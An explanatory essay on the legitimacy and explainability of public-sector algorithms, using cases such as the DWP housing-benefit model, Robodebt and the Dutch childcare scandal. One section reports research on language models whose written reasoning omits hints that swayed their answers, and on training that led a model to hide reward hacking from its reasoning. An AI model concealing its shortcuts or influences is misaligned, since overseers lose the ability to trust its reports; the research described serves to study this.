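# Explainability and the legitimacy of public algorithms: glass-box systems, black-box systems and the case for human control

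## Public algorithms, legitimacy and human control

A public algorithm is a computer system that makes, or helps to make, a public authority's decisions about people. Tax offices use them to pick returns for audit. Welfare agencies use them to work out who qualifies for a benefit and which claims to check, and some criminal courts use them to estimate who is likely to reoffend. In most cases an official still makes the final decision, though authorities are handing more of the work to these systems.

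The word "algorithm" covers different kinds of system. In hand-coded systems, people write the decision rules. Other systems learn their rules from data. These are glass-box systems if at least experts can inspect what the system has learned, and black-box systems if even experts cannot do so in any meaningful way. Confusing the types leads to bad arguments. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent and much-cited research on AI in government and found that 41 percent of the papers drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support.

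### A flagged claim

Suppose a woman receives housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. A computer system scores her claim as high risk, and the authority opens a fraud investigation. It writes to ask her for bank statements and her tenancy agreement. If she does not answer in time, the payments stop.

The claimant is invented, but Britain has a system much like the one that flagged her. Since 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has scored every live housing-benefit claim each month and sent the scores to local councils, which pay the benefit. According to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, a guidance document for councils from 2021, the model consists of logistic and linear equations, formulas that weigh facts about a claim and turn them into a probability or a sum of money. There are eleven such facts, among them the claimant's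 age, gender, savings, type of tenancy and number of dependants. The department's analysts estimate the reduction that they expect on a claim like this:

expected reduction = (chance that the benefit stops × current benefit) + (chance that it falls × expected size of the fall)

For a hypothetical claimant on £100 with a 10 percent chance of losing the benefit and a 20 percent chance of a £30 cut, the score is £10 plus £6, or £16. A claim can score high because a change is likely, because the award is large, or both. Under the 2021 guidance, DWP flagged the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country for councils to check. This is a glass-box system because experts can read the equations.

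The real flag is milder than the invented one. It leads to a check for unreported changes, with no accusation of fraud. Test Valley Borough Council, in *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, tells claimants that being selected does not mean they are under suspicion, but warns that it will suspend the claim of anyone who fails to complete the check within a month. Redditch Borough Council, in *Housing Benefit Accuracy Review*, explains to residents that DWP used a risk model to predict whose circumstances had most likely changed. A resident learns from this explanation that a model picked her claim, but not which facts raised her score.

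The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained three years of DWP data and reported in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that one in three of the flagged people whom councils checked was receiving the wrong amount. In the pilot that DWP had cited to justify the scheme, the figure was two in three. The Guardian, in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), put the number of people who had wrongly faced investigation at more than 200,000. Even the one-in-three figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because DWP lets councils record a successful result when a claimant does not respond and the council ends the claim. But the figures include no hit rate for claims that officials picked by hand or at random, so they cannot show whether the model did better or worse than those alternatives.

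DWP has since made checks less dependent on scores. Every live claim still gets a score, but under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), councils need not check claims in score order, and DWP funds them to check their standard pension-age claims regardless of score.

### Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

The claimant could complain that the authority got her case wrong, since she had reported every change. She could also complain that it had no right to investigate her in this way, even if the investigators had found an overpayment. Her second complaint is about legitimacy, an authority's right to make and enforce a decision. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher Danaher describes legitimacy as the property that coercive public decision-making must have to exercise authority over people's lives rightfully. An investigation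 backed by the power to stop someone's rent money is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) treats legitimacy as a virtue both of political institutions and of the decisions made within them, so one can question the legitimacy of a single benefit decision without questioning that of the whole state.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes this descriptive concept from the normative one, which concerns whether the authority actually has that right. An authority can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A council might win a claimant's trust with a courteous letter about a scoring system that breaks the law, while another might act within its rights and still seem like a bully to everyone it deals with. Surveys and experiments with citizens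 measure the belief but cannot by themselves establish the right. Some philosophers connect the two through a publicity requirement, under which citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately.

Philosophers disagree about where the right comes from. On the instrumental view, it comes from good outcomes. Procedures are tools for aims such as reducing crime or paying benefits correctly, and they are more legitimate the better they serve those aims. To assess the claimant's case, an instrumentalist would ask whether the scoring system finds more wrong payments, with less harm to innocent people, than other ways of choosing whom to investigate.

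Proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal outcome in advance, so they look for virtues in a procedure that don't depend on its results. Danaher gives the example of a process that the people affected can understand and contribute to. A proceduralist would ask whether a claimant could find out the authority's case against her, and whether anyone listened to her answer.

The mixed view counts both outcomes and procedure. Danaher prefers it, partly because the pure views have consequences that few people would accept. On the pure instrumental view, which Danaher is not sure anyone actually holds, an authority could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty made its decisions more accurate. If only procedure mattered, it could justify a process that plainly led to bad decisions, so long as it treated people with respect and let them take part. Danaher's other reason is that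 the border between outcome and procedure is blurred. The claimant's weeks of worry and the rent she could not pay might count as a bad result of the investigation or as unfair treatment during it. On the mixed view they matter either way, so nobody has to decide which they are.

Anyone who holds the mixed view, though, has to say how much accuracy can make up for how much unfairness, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Peter (2020) observes in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* that the debate tends to centre on the relative importance of procedural and substantive values. Two people could agree on every fact about the housing-benefit model, including its error rate, and still disagree about whether DWP has the right to use it.

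### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot understand it. *How the machine thinks*, a paper on machine learning and its social uses, distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, when the person trying to understand the system lacks the skill to do so. The third comes from the characteristics of machine-learning systems and the scale at which they work.

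The claimant could face any of them. If the authority refused to publish the weights in its equations, the problem would be secrecy, and disclosure would solve it. If it published them, she might still be unable to read a logistic equation, but a statistician or a welfare adviser could read it for her. If the authority used a black-box system, the adviser could not follow it either. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can also exceed what a human mind can follow, so this kind of complexity is not limited to systems that learn.

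Writers do not all use "opacity" in the same way. Danaher reserves it for systems that are beyond human understanding, and uses "hiddenness" for concerns about the covert collection and use of personal data. He separates the two because hiddenness is a concern about privacy, while opacity is a concern about whether citizens can take part in public decisions at all.

A lawsuit over Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, gives a current example of secrecy. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot programme called WISeR in six states. Doctors there who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain treatments must ask beforehand, and private companies assess the requests with the help of AI. On January 29 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requested the programme's records under the Freedom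 of Information Act, including the contracts, the method of payment, and any tests of the companies' technology for accuracy, bias or explainability. CMS acknowledged the request but missed both legal deadlines, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). EFF sued on March 25. Its lawyers called the algorithms' workings "opaque" and said there was little information even about their training data.

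In September EFF published about 1,000 pages of records obtained through the suit, including contracts, status reports and complaints from medical providers. It found in them that two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the programme's first three months and that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. EFF released over 800 more pages on October 27 (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). Yet at the start of December, EFF still said on its page about the case that little is known about how the algorithms work.

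EFF is a party to the dispute and campaigns for legal limits on such systems, so its reading of the records calls for some caution. Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the agency's letters to the companies do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. The gap in the disclosures matters more to the question of opacity than the complaints do. Outsiders now know how CMS pays the companies and how late some of the answers came, but they cannot tell whether the systems are glass-box or black-box. Secrecy prevents them from finding out whether the systems are also opaque because of their complexity.

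### Human control

The usual terms for people's role in automated systems come from the debate about military drones. A system with a human in the loop acts only on a person's command. A system with a human on the loop acts on its own, but a person oversees it and can override it. A system with the human out of the loop acts with no oversight or override. Danaher applies these terms to tax enforcement. An in-the-loop system selects people for audit when an official asks it to. An on-the-loop system constantly sifts the data and issues recommendations, or even court summonses, which officials may or may not carry out. An out-of-the-loop system handles everything itself.

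These terms are useful but leave a lot out. They describe a person's place in the process, but not whether that person can judge what the machine has done. Danaher himself warns that people in or on the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess a system that is too complex to interpret. The terms also suit a single decision, up to the moment it takes effect. They fit poorly when an official studies a year of results, or when a tribunal hears the claimant's complaint six months later.

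Human control, meaning officials' power to check, correct or stop a system, can be divided into three forms. In case review, a person checks each output before it takes effect. For the claimant, an official would look at the flag and decide whether it warranted an investigation. An official who first sees her file during the investigation is instead checking whether she was overpaid. In the Medicare programme, a clinician must review every denial. Such review can change many outcomes. EFF cites Texas officials as saying that 62 percent of requests there were approved initially and 84 percent after human review, though these percentages alone do not show which set of decisions was better.

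In system supervision, people set a system's goals and monitor its overall results rather than individual cases, and they can change the system or switch it off. DWP set a goal when it decided that its model should look for reductions in benefit and ignore people who were receiving too little. Officials checking individual flags could not have corrected for that choice. CMS was supervising when it wrote to four of its six contractors in early 2026. Hanson reports that it told one that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter and threatened to withhold another's pay. How much authority CMS has kept is disputed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors.

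In an appeal, somebody re-examines a decision because the person affected has challenged it. In the Medicare programme, the contractor also loses its payment for a case when an appeal succeeds, which gives it some reason to avoid mistakes. But people can appeal only if they know there is a decision to challenge and can find an argument against it, and opacity can hinder both.

An argument against one form of human control may not apply to the others. Suppose officials review the flags raised by a very reliable system, and most of the flags they overrule are correct. That would be a reason to give up case review, but not to disband the team that monitors the system or to refuse the claimant a hearing.

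Her case raises two questions. Must the system that flagged her be explainable for the authority to have the right to act on the flag? And if a system became better than officials at identifying wrong payments, would it need less human control, and in which of the three forms?

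## How glass-box and black-box systems reach a decision

The explanation an authority can give the claimant depends on the kind of system that flagged her. Rystrøm and colleagues sort public algorithms into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. They separate two classes only where the difference matters to government, for instance because it affects whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result. A change that only makes predictions more accurate does not move a system into another class.

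### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor can read the rules of a hand-coded system and compare them with the law. The system can also print a record that lists, in order, the rules it applied and the facts to which it applied them. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) traces this practice to expert systems, programs that apply a large collection of rules meant to capture a specialist's knowledge. Such a record is a faithful explanation, meaning that it reports what actually produced the result.

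Reading the rules reveals some faults but not all. The software that decides eligibility for benefits in Florida, Texas and California went wrong mostly because programmers coded rules incorrectly or distorted the policy when translating it into code, and a careful reader can catch such mistakes. But Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule does not mention sex, yet it could discriminate against women on maternity leave. An auditor would have to run it on real claims to find out whether it does.

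Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a glass-box system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to score families from 1 to 20 for their risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression that its designers fitted to historical child-welfare records. Auditors can check its coefficients, the weights it gives to different facts, to see which facts raise a family's score. But the coefficients do not show whether the records are trustworthy. If officials used to investigate poor families more readily than others, a model fitted to their records may repeat that pattern, even though auditors can see every weight.

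Auditors of a black-box system can see its inputs, its outputs and the numbers inside it, but those numbers do not form a rule that anyone can read. Auditors therefore have to test the system's behaviour by feeding in cases and comparing the results. Amazon once trained a system on ten years of CVs to screen job applicants, and it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. The bias came from many weak signals in combination rather than from any single line in the system, so anyone checking for it would have had to examine the scores.

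General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, are black boxes that a company trains on a broad task like predicting the next word. An authority then adapts them to its own work. This makes auditing harder, because an outside supplier usually controls the training data and the design. The auditor can still read the authority's instructions to the model and test its answers, but the tests must fit the work the model will do. New York City did too little of this testing before it launched MyCity, a chatbot meant to guide business owners through local regulations, and the chatbot's answers included the false claim that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

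Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that pursue a goal over many steps, for example by searching databases and acting on what they find. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, as an agentic system. An auditor needs a log of everything the agent did. Someone also has to watch the agent while it runs, because it may change a record or send a letter before anyone reviews the outcome.

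### Reading the flag off the weights

Suppose that the system that flagged the claimant is a logistic regression with only two facts in it: whether she reported a change in her circumstances late, and whether the income she declared differs from her tax record. Each fact counts as 1 if it is true of her and 0 if it is not. With invented weights, the equation might be:

score = −3 + (1.5 × late report) + (0.9 × income mismatch)

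Both facts are true of her, so her score is −3 + 1.5 + 0.9, or −0.6. A second formula turns the score into a probability that her benefit is wrong:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Here e is a constant, roughly 2.718. A score of −0.6 gives a probability of about 35 percent. Without the late report her score would have been −2.1 and her probability about 11 percent. Two facts allow only four kinds of file:

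| Late report | Income mismatch | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −3.0 | 5% |
| No | Yes | −2.1 | 11% |
| Yes | No | −1.5 | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | −0.6 | 35% |

If the authority flags every claim above 30 percent, neither fact alone is enough to trigger a flag. It flagged the claimant because her file contains both. An adviser with a calculator could work this out from the published weights without the authority's help, and would also see which fact to dispute. If the claimant can prove that her report arrived on time, her probability falls to 11 percent and the authority no longer has grounds to flag her.

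A weight of 1.5 means that a late report multiplies the odds of an overpayment by about 4.5, whatever else is in the file. It does not mean an increase of 1.5 percentage points. A late report raises the probability by 13 percentage points for someone whose income matches the tax record and by 24 for someone whose income does not. The weight reflects an association between late reporting and overpayments in past claims, which does not prove that late reporting causes overpayments.

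People disagree about what counts as a readable model. A glass-box system is defined as one that experts can inspect. In the law review article *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) use a stricter test and call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each input contributes to the prediction. They note that calling logistic regression interpretable in this sense assumes quite a lot of statistical knowledge.

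A single weight is also a crude instrument. A report that arrives two days late probably means less than one that arrives three months late, and the equation above treats them alike. Additive models fix this by replacing each weight with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(days late) + f₂(size of income mismatch) + …

A well-known type is the explainable boosting machine. Its training algorithm starts with a flat curve for each fact and cycles through the facts repeatedly. At each step it adjusts one curve slightly to reduce the remaining errors, using a very small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests). After thousands of adjustments, the result is a set of graphs, one per fact. The adviser could find "90 days late" on the first graph, read off a contribution of, say, 1.5, do the same on the other graphs and add up the contributions. These models can also include terms for pairs of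 facts, in case a late report matters more when the incomes disagree. Each added pair makes the sum longer to read, so designers usually limit the number of pairs.

### Models with no such reading

Additive models are readable because a fact contributes the same amount to the score in every file, apart from the listed pairs. In a random forest, a fact's contribution can depend on the other facts in the file. The training algorithm grows hundreds of decision trees, each from a different random sample of past claims, with a random selection of facts available at each branch. One tree might test first for a late report, then for savings, then for age. Another might start with the type of tenancy and test for lateness only among private tenants. The forest's output is the average of all the trees' outputs.

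Anyone can read one of these trees, but the forest has no weight for "late report". Lateness raises the score on some branches and lowers it on others, so its effect on this claimant's score depends on her path through several hundred trees.

A neural network passes the facts through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. An auditor could print out every weight, perhaps millions of them, without finding one that belongs to lateness alone, because the network spreads each fact across many units and mixes it with other facts there.

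Babic and Cohen show that even a small neural network can be hard to explain. They imagine a law school that admits applicants on two numbers, their college grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They made up data for 150 students and fitted a linear model and a neural network with little more than a dozen units in its middle layer. The linear model misclassified nine students and the network six, but results on invented data cannot show whether opaque models are more accurate in practice. An applicant rejected under the linear model could calculate which combinations of grades and test scores would get her admitted the next year. An applicant rejected under the network could only try combinations one by one, and only if the school let her run it.

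### When a glass box grows too large

Rystrøm and colleagues accept that a regression with thousands of variables, or a decision tree with very many branches, can also easily become too complex for a human mind to follow.

Suppose the authority expands its equation from two facts to 5,000. Each contribution is still a weight times a value, and software can list them all exactly. But the ten largest might make up only a small part of the claimant's score, with the rest spread across thousands of tiny contributions. A letter naming the top three would then be accurate but leave out most of what took her over the threshold.

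A model's weights are harder to interpret when the facts it uses overlap. If a person's file records late reports, missed letters and lapsed deadlines, the model may split the weight of one underlying pattern among the three. It may even give one a large positive weight and another a negative weight, so that each is misleading on its own.

Still, the regression with 5,000 variables is easier to audit than a random forest or a neural network. An auditor can calculate exactly how much one fact added to a claimant's score with a single multiplication, and can check whether nationality is among the variables without reading the other 4,999. But nobody can keep the whole equation in mind and judge whether it is a sensible way to choose claims for investigation.

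Rystrøm and colleagues count a system as glass-box as long as its logic is "meaningfully inspectable". The case is hard to classify because that phrase could mean being able to explain a single decision or being able to understand the system as a whole. An explanation of one decision might be enough for the claimant, who wants to know about her own flag. A parliament deciding whether to permit the system at all would need to understand the whole system.

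### Explanations after the fact

When a model has no readable weights, designers can use an after-the-fact explanation, in which a separate method or the model itself explains an output after the model has produced it. The main methods produce different kinds of explanation.

Local approximation produces a simple stand-in for the black box that is meant to hold only near one case. The best-known version is LIME, by Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues. Suppose a black-box system has put the claimant's probability at 35 percent. LIME makes many altered copies of her file, perhaps one without the late report and another with a different tenancy, and runs each of them through the black box. It gives more weight to the copies that resemble her real file. Then it fits a small linear model to the results and presents the weights of that model as the explanation. If f is the black box and g the simple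 model, LIME looks for the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, and πₓ gives more weight to errors close to her case x. Ω penalizes complexity, which keeps g short enough to read. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics alone cannot determine how to measure error, closeness or complexity. Somebody has to choose these measures, and different choices could produce a different explanation of the same flag.

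Feature attribution divides an output among the facts that went into it. SHAP, a method by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, does this with Shapley values, which were originally used in game theory to share a joint payoff among players. The method adds the facts one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

In the table above, adding the late report first raises the probability from 5 to 18 percent, a rise of 13 points. Adding it after the income mismatch raises the probability from 11 to 35 percent, a rise of 24 points. The late report's share is the average of the two, 18.5 points. The mismatch's share, calculated the same way, is 11.5 points, and the shares add up to the 30 points between 5 and 35. Ten facts can be added in over 3.6 million orders, so for larger models the software often estimates the average from a sample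 of orders.

The shares can mislead the claimant. If she reads that the late report accounts for 18.5 of her 35 points, she may expect a probability of 16.5 percent without it, but the real figure is 11 percent. An attribution averages a fact's effect over imaginary orders of adding the facts, so it does not show what would have happened if one fact had been different.

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the result. For example, it might tell someone that the system would not have flagged them if they had reported on time. To find such a change, software alters the file in many ways, runs each version through the system and keeps the smallest change that reverses the output. Related "recourse" algorithms generate candidate changes that would reverse a decision. De Bruijn and colleagues describe these algorithms as promising but in need of further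 development before large-scale use.

A decision usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. The claimant would not have been flagged if she had reported on time, or if her income had matched, so the authority chooses which explanation to put in the letter. Some counterfactuals are also of no use to her. DWP's model includes age, and in a model like that it could be true that she would not have been flagged if she were ten years older.

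### Whether these explanations mislead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, designers should stop trying to explain black boxes and build interpretable models instead. Babic and Cohen draw on her work to argue against LIME and similar methods, which use a simple model to explain a black box. The simple model cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, the authority could use the simple model alone. So the explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the person who receives it usually cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

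In the law-school example, a straight line approximates the curved boundary that the neural network draws between admission and rejection. For applicants near the average, with an LSAT score around 165 and a grade average around 3.6, the line and the curve almost coincide. At an LSAT score of 175, they are far apart. An applicant who trusted the line would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, but the network requires at least 3.4.

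LIME would draw a new line for each applicant. Babic and Cohen acknowledge this but count it as another fault. If every applicant receives a different formula, none of them has received the formula the school used. They compare this to someone who rejects a man for being under six feet tall and a month later is seriously dating a man who is five foot eight. The stated reason fitted the first man's case, but it cannot have been the real reason. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they make clear that they do not mean to treat software as a person.

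The dating comparison is weaker than it looks, because the dater stated a general rule and then broke it, whereas a local approximation describes only how the output changes around one file. A curve has different slopes in different places, so two different local accounts can both be right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models, defends a standard of this kind, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps readers predict the model's answers in similar cases. It cites LIME and SHAP as methods that fit simple models around a case for this purpose. By that standard, the line in the law-school example works well at 165, and the mistake is to use it at 175, where it fits badly.

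This reply works better for auditors than for claimants. An auditor who suspects that a system relies on age can compare thousands of local explanations and then test the system directly, so one bad explanation does little harm. A claimant has only one letter, and if it names the wrong fact, she may spend her time before the deadline disproving something that did not affect the decision. De Bruijn and colleagues add that advanced methods often produce explanations that only experts can interpret, and that simplifying them for the public makes them even less accurate about how the system reached its decision. Explanations also go out of date when a system keeps learning from new data.

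Critics have less reason to call a counterfactual explanation inaccurate, because anyone with access to the system can check it by running the altered file. They can still object to the choice of counterfactual, since several can be true of the same flag.

Rudin's advice is hard to fault when a glass-box model works equally well, because using one avoids these difficulties. The dispute matters when the glass-box model performs worse. Babic and Cohen accept that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, and they would rather lawmakers face that trade-off openly than pretend that after-the-fact explanations have removed it.

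### Language models' accounts of their own answers

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, and many also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles the record an expert system prints, which lists the rules that produced its result. A chain of thought is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer, so researchers have had to test whether it is faithful.

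In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. He gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included an attribution of the answer to a Stanford professor, a statement that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a statement that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Over 41,832 runs, models switched to the answer in a text hint 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

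Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others, citing the stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, the professor 53.9 percent and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 percent. Benefit files contain influences much like the last two, such as a caseworker's note that a claim looks suspicious, or last year's flag. The models in Young's study were answering exam questions, so the rates may not carry over, but if the pattern does, a model's reasoning would be most likely to leave out these influences.

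Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a rough keyword count. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An authority that gave a claimant only the final answer would leave out the more informative part of the output.

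These figures depend a good deal on the counting method. For the main results, Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, raised the overall rate to 82.6 percent and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 percent.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) rejects this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that searching for particular words can mislead. Its experiments used three fairly small models. The objection has some force as a point about what "faithful" means, since every step a model writes down could have contributed to its answer even if one influence is missing. But if the missing influence was the caseworker's note, the explanation would not help the claimant much,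 because the note is what she would want to challenge.

Other experiments measure whether explanations help people predict what a model will do, and their results are more encouraging. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both human participants and language models acting as judges. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the test questions. The human participants also became more confident, which is good only to the extent that they became more accurate.

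Models have more trouble producing counterfactuals about themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between proposing changes that reverse the model's output and keeping those changes small. Without further instruction, models tended to propose changes that reversed the output only because they were so large. This is like telling the claimant that she would not have been flagged if her file had been completely different.

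*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at identifying edits that change their own decisions. It also tested a prompt that guided the model with a rationale, which made the edits smaller and closer to what human readers would pick, but less faithful. Officials who choose the explanations that read best could therefore end up with the less accurate ones.

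Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google analysed how the run affected reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

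In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. A benefits authority might be tempted to apply such pressure, for example by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a claimant's nationality. The model could then stop mentioning nationality in its reasoning while its flags still depended on it.

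## The difference between explaining, justifying and giving reasons

Suppose the claimant receives a perfectly faithful explanation that her late report and income mismatch together took her over the threshold. She now knows why the system picked her, but not whether the authority is allowed to pick people this way or which legal power lets it demand her bank statements.

An explanation is an account of how or why an output came about. When an algorithm flags someone, for example, the explanation might consist of two recorded facts, their weights and a threshold. It is true if those things produced the flag, even if the flag was a mistake.

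Justifying a decision means showing that it is right by the legal or moral standards that apply to it. To justify the flag, the authority would have to show that the law allows it to select claims by score, that it may use these two facts, and that both are true of her. If she reported on time and a clerk typed the wrong date, the explanation is still correct, but the flag is not justified. How much the authority has to show also depends on what it wants to do. A 35 percent chance of an overpayment may be enough to ask her for documents, but it cannot support a finding that she owes money, because by the model's estimate she probably doesn't.

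A statement of reasons sets out the legal and factual grounds that an authority gives for its decision. The claimant would receive a letter stating the regulation, the facts the authority relies on and the connection between them. By sending it, the authority commits itself to those grounds, and she can challenge them on appeal. If the grounds are bad, the authority has given reasons without justifying its decision. French lawyers call such a statement the *motivation* of a decision, and English texts on European law sometimes refer to a duty to "motivate". This means a duty to state grounds, though an English reader could easily take it for a duty to reveal the official's motives.

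*Record Sufficiency* (2026) traces the contrast between explanation and justification to the researchers Henin and Le Métayer. It reports their argument that explainability is not enough for legitimacy, and that an authority must also be able to justify its decisions and let people contest them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds that officials and the people they decide about may disagree on what counts as a useful justification. For example, an official might point to the overpayments that checks recover, while the claimant wants to know why a late form should count against her at all.

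### Robodebt: a simple rule without a legal basis

Robodebt, the hand-coded system that Australia used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, followed a rule that is easy to understand. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's employment income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services inferred that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to prove otherwise. If they could not, the department demanded money back.

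Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of undeclared earnings for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might need payslips from five years earlier to clear herself.

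That is a complete explanation of her debt, and it shows the flaw in the calculation. Her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which an annual total cannot establish. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the scheme did not follow the method of calculating income in the Social Security Act 1991 and that its results were frequently inaccurate. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* quotes a passage of the inquiry's report saying that officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. The arithmetic was the same in both periods, but the government could not justify treating the average as sufficient proof of a debt.

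During a class action, the government admitted that debts based on averaging had no proper legal basis. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

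A rule can be easy to explain even if nobody explains it to the people who need to know. The Royal Commission found that the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles to it, although the Department of Social Services had advised that this use of averaging was unlawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared four other people. One official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law.

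Still, the rule's simplicity helped critics challenge it. By the end of 2016, they were publicly questioning the accuracy of averaging and suggesting that it might be unlawful. They could do so because they understood the method well enough to compare it with the statute. Stopping the scheme took almost three more years and advice from the government's own Solicitor-General.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made separate recommendations on explanation and justification. Where government automates decisions, the Commission wanted plain-language accounts of how the process works, algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a clear path to review. It also wanted every new policy proposal to state whether it would require a change in the law. This last recommendation comes closest to addressing the original fault, since a truthful answer in 2015 would have alerted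 ministers to the legal problem.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: scores without an explanation

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began using a self-learning "risk classification model" to score applications for childcare benefit. The model changed how it worked based on experience, without a programmer writing the changes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on parliamentary papers and a regulator's investigation, reports that the authorities suspended benefits for the families the model selected and investigated them. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving a signature off a childcare contract, had to repay large sums at once. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

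Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that an official had to review each flagged case by hand but received no information about why the score was high. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* points out that the tax authorities refused to clarify their decisions, partly because the officials themselves had no idea. The families therefore had neither an explanation of the score nor a usable statement of reasons for what the authorities did next.

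One of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authorities had used this information and reported in July 2020. It found that they had broken data-protection law in three ways, two of them discriminatory, as members of the lower house noted in written questions (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The government minister responsible for the benefit accepted the regulator's conclusions and repeated this in a letter (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

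To reach such a finding, people need to know only that nationality raised the scores and that the authority had no good ground for using it. They can therefore sometimes show that a system is unjustified while most of its workings remain unexplained.

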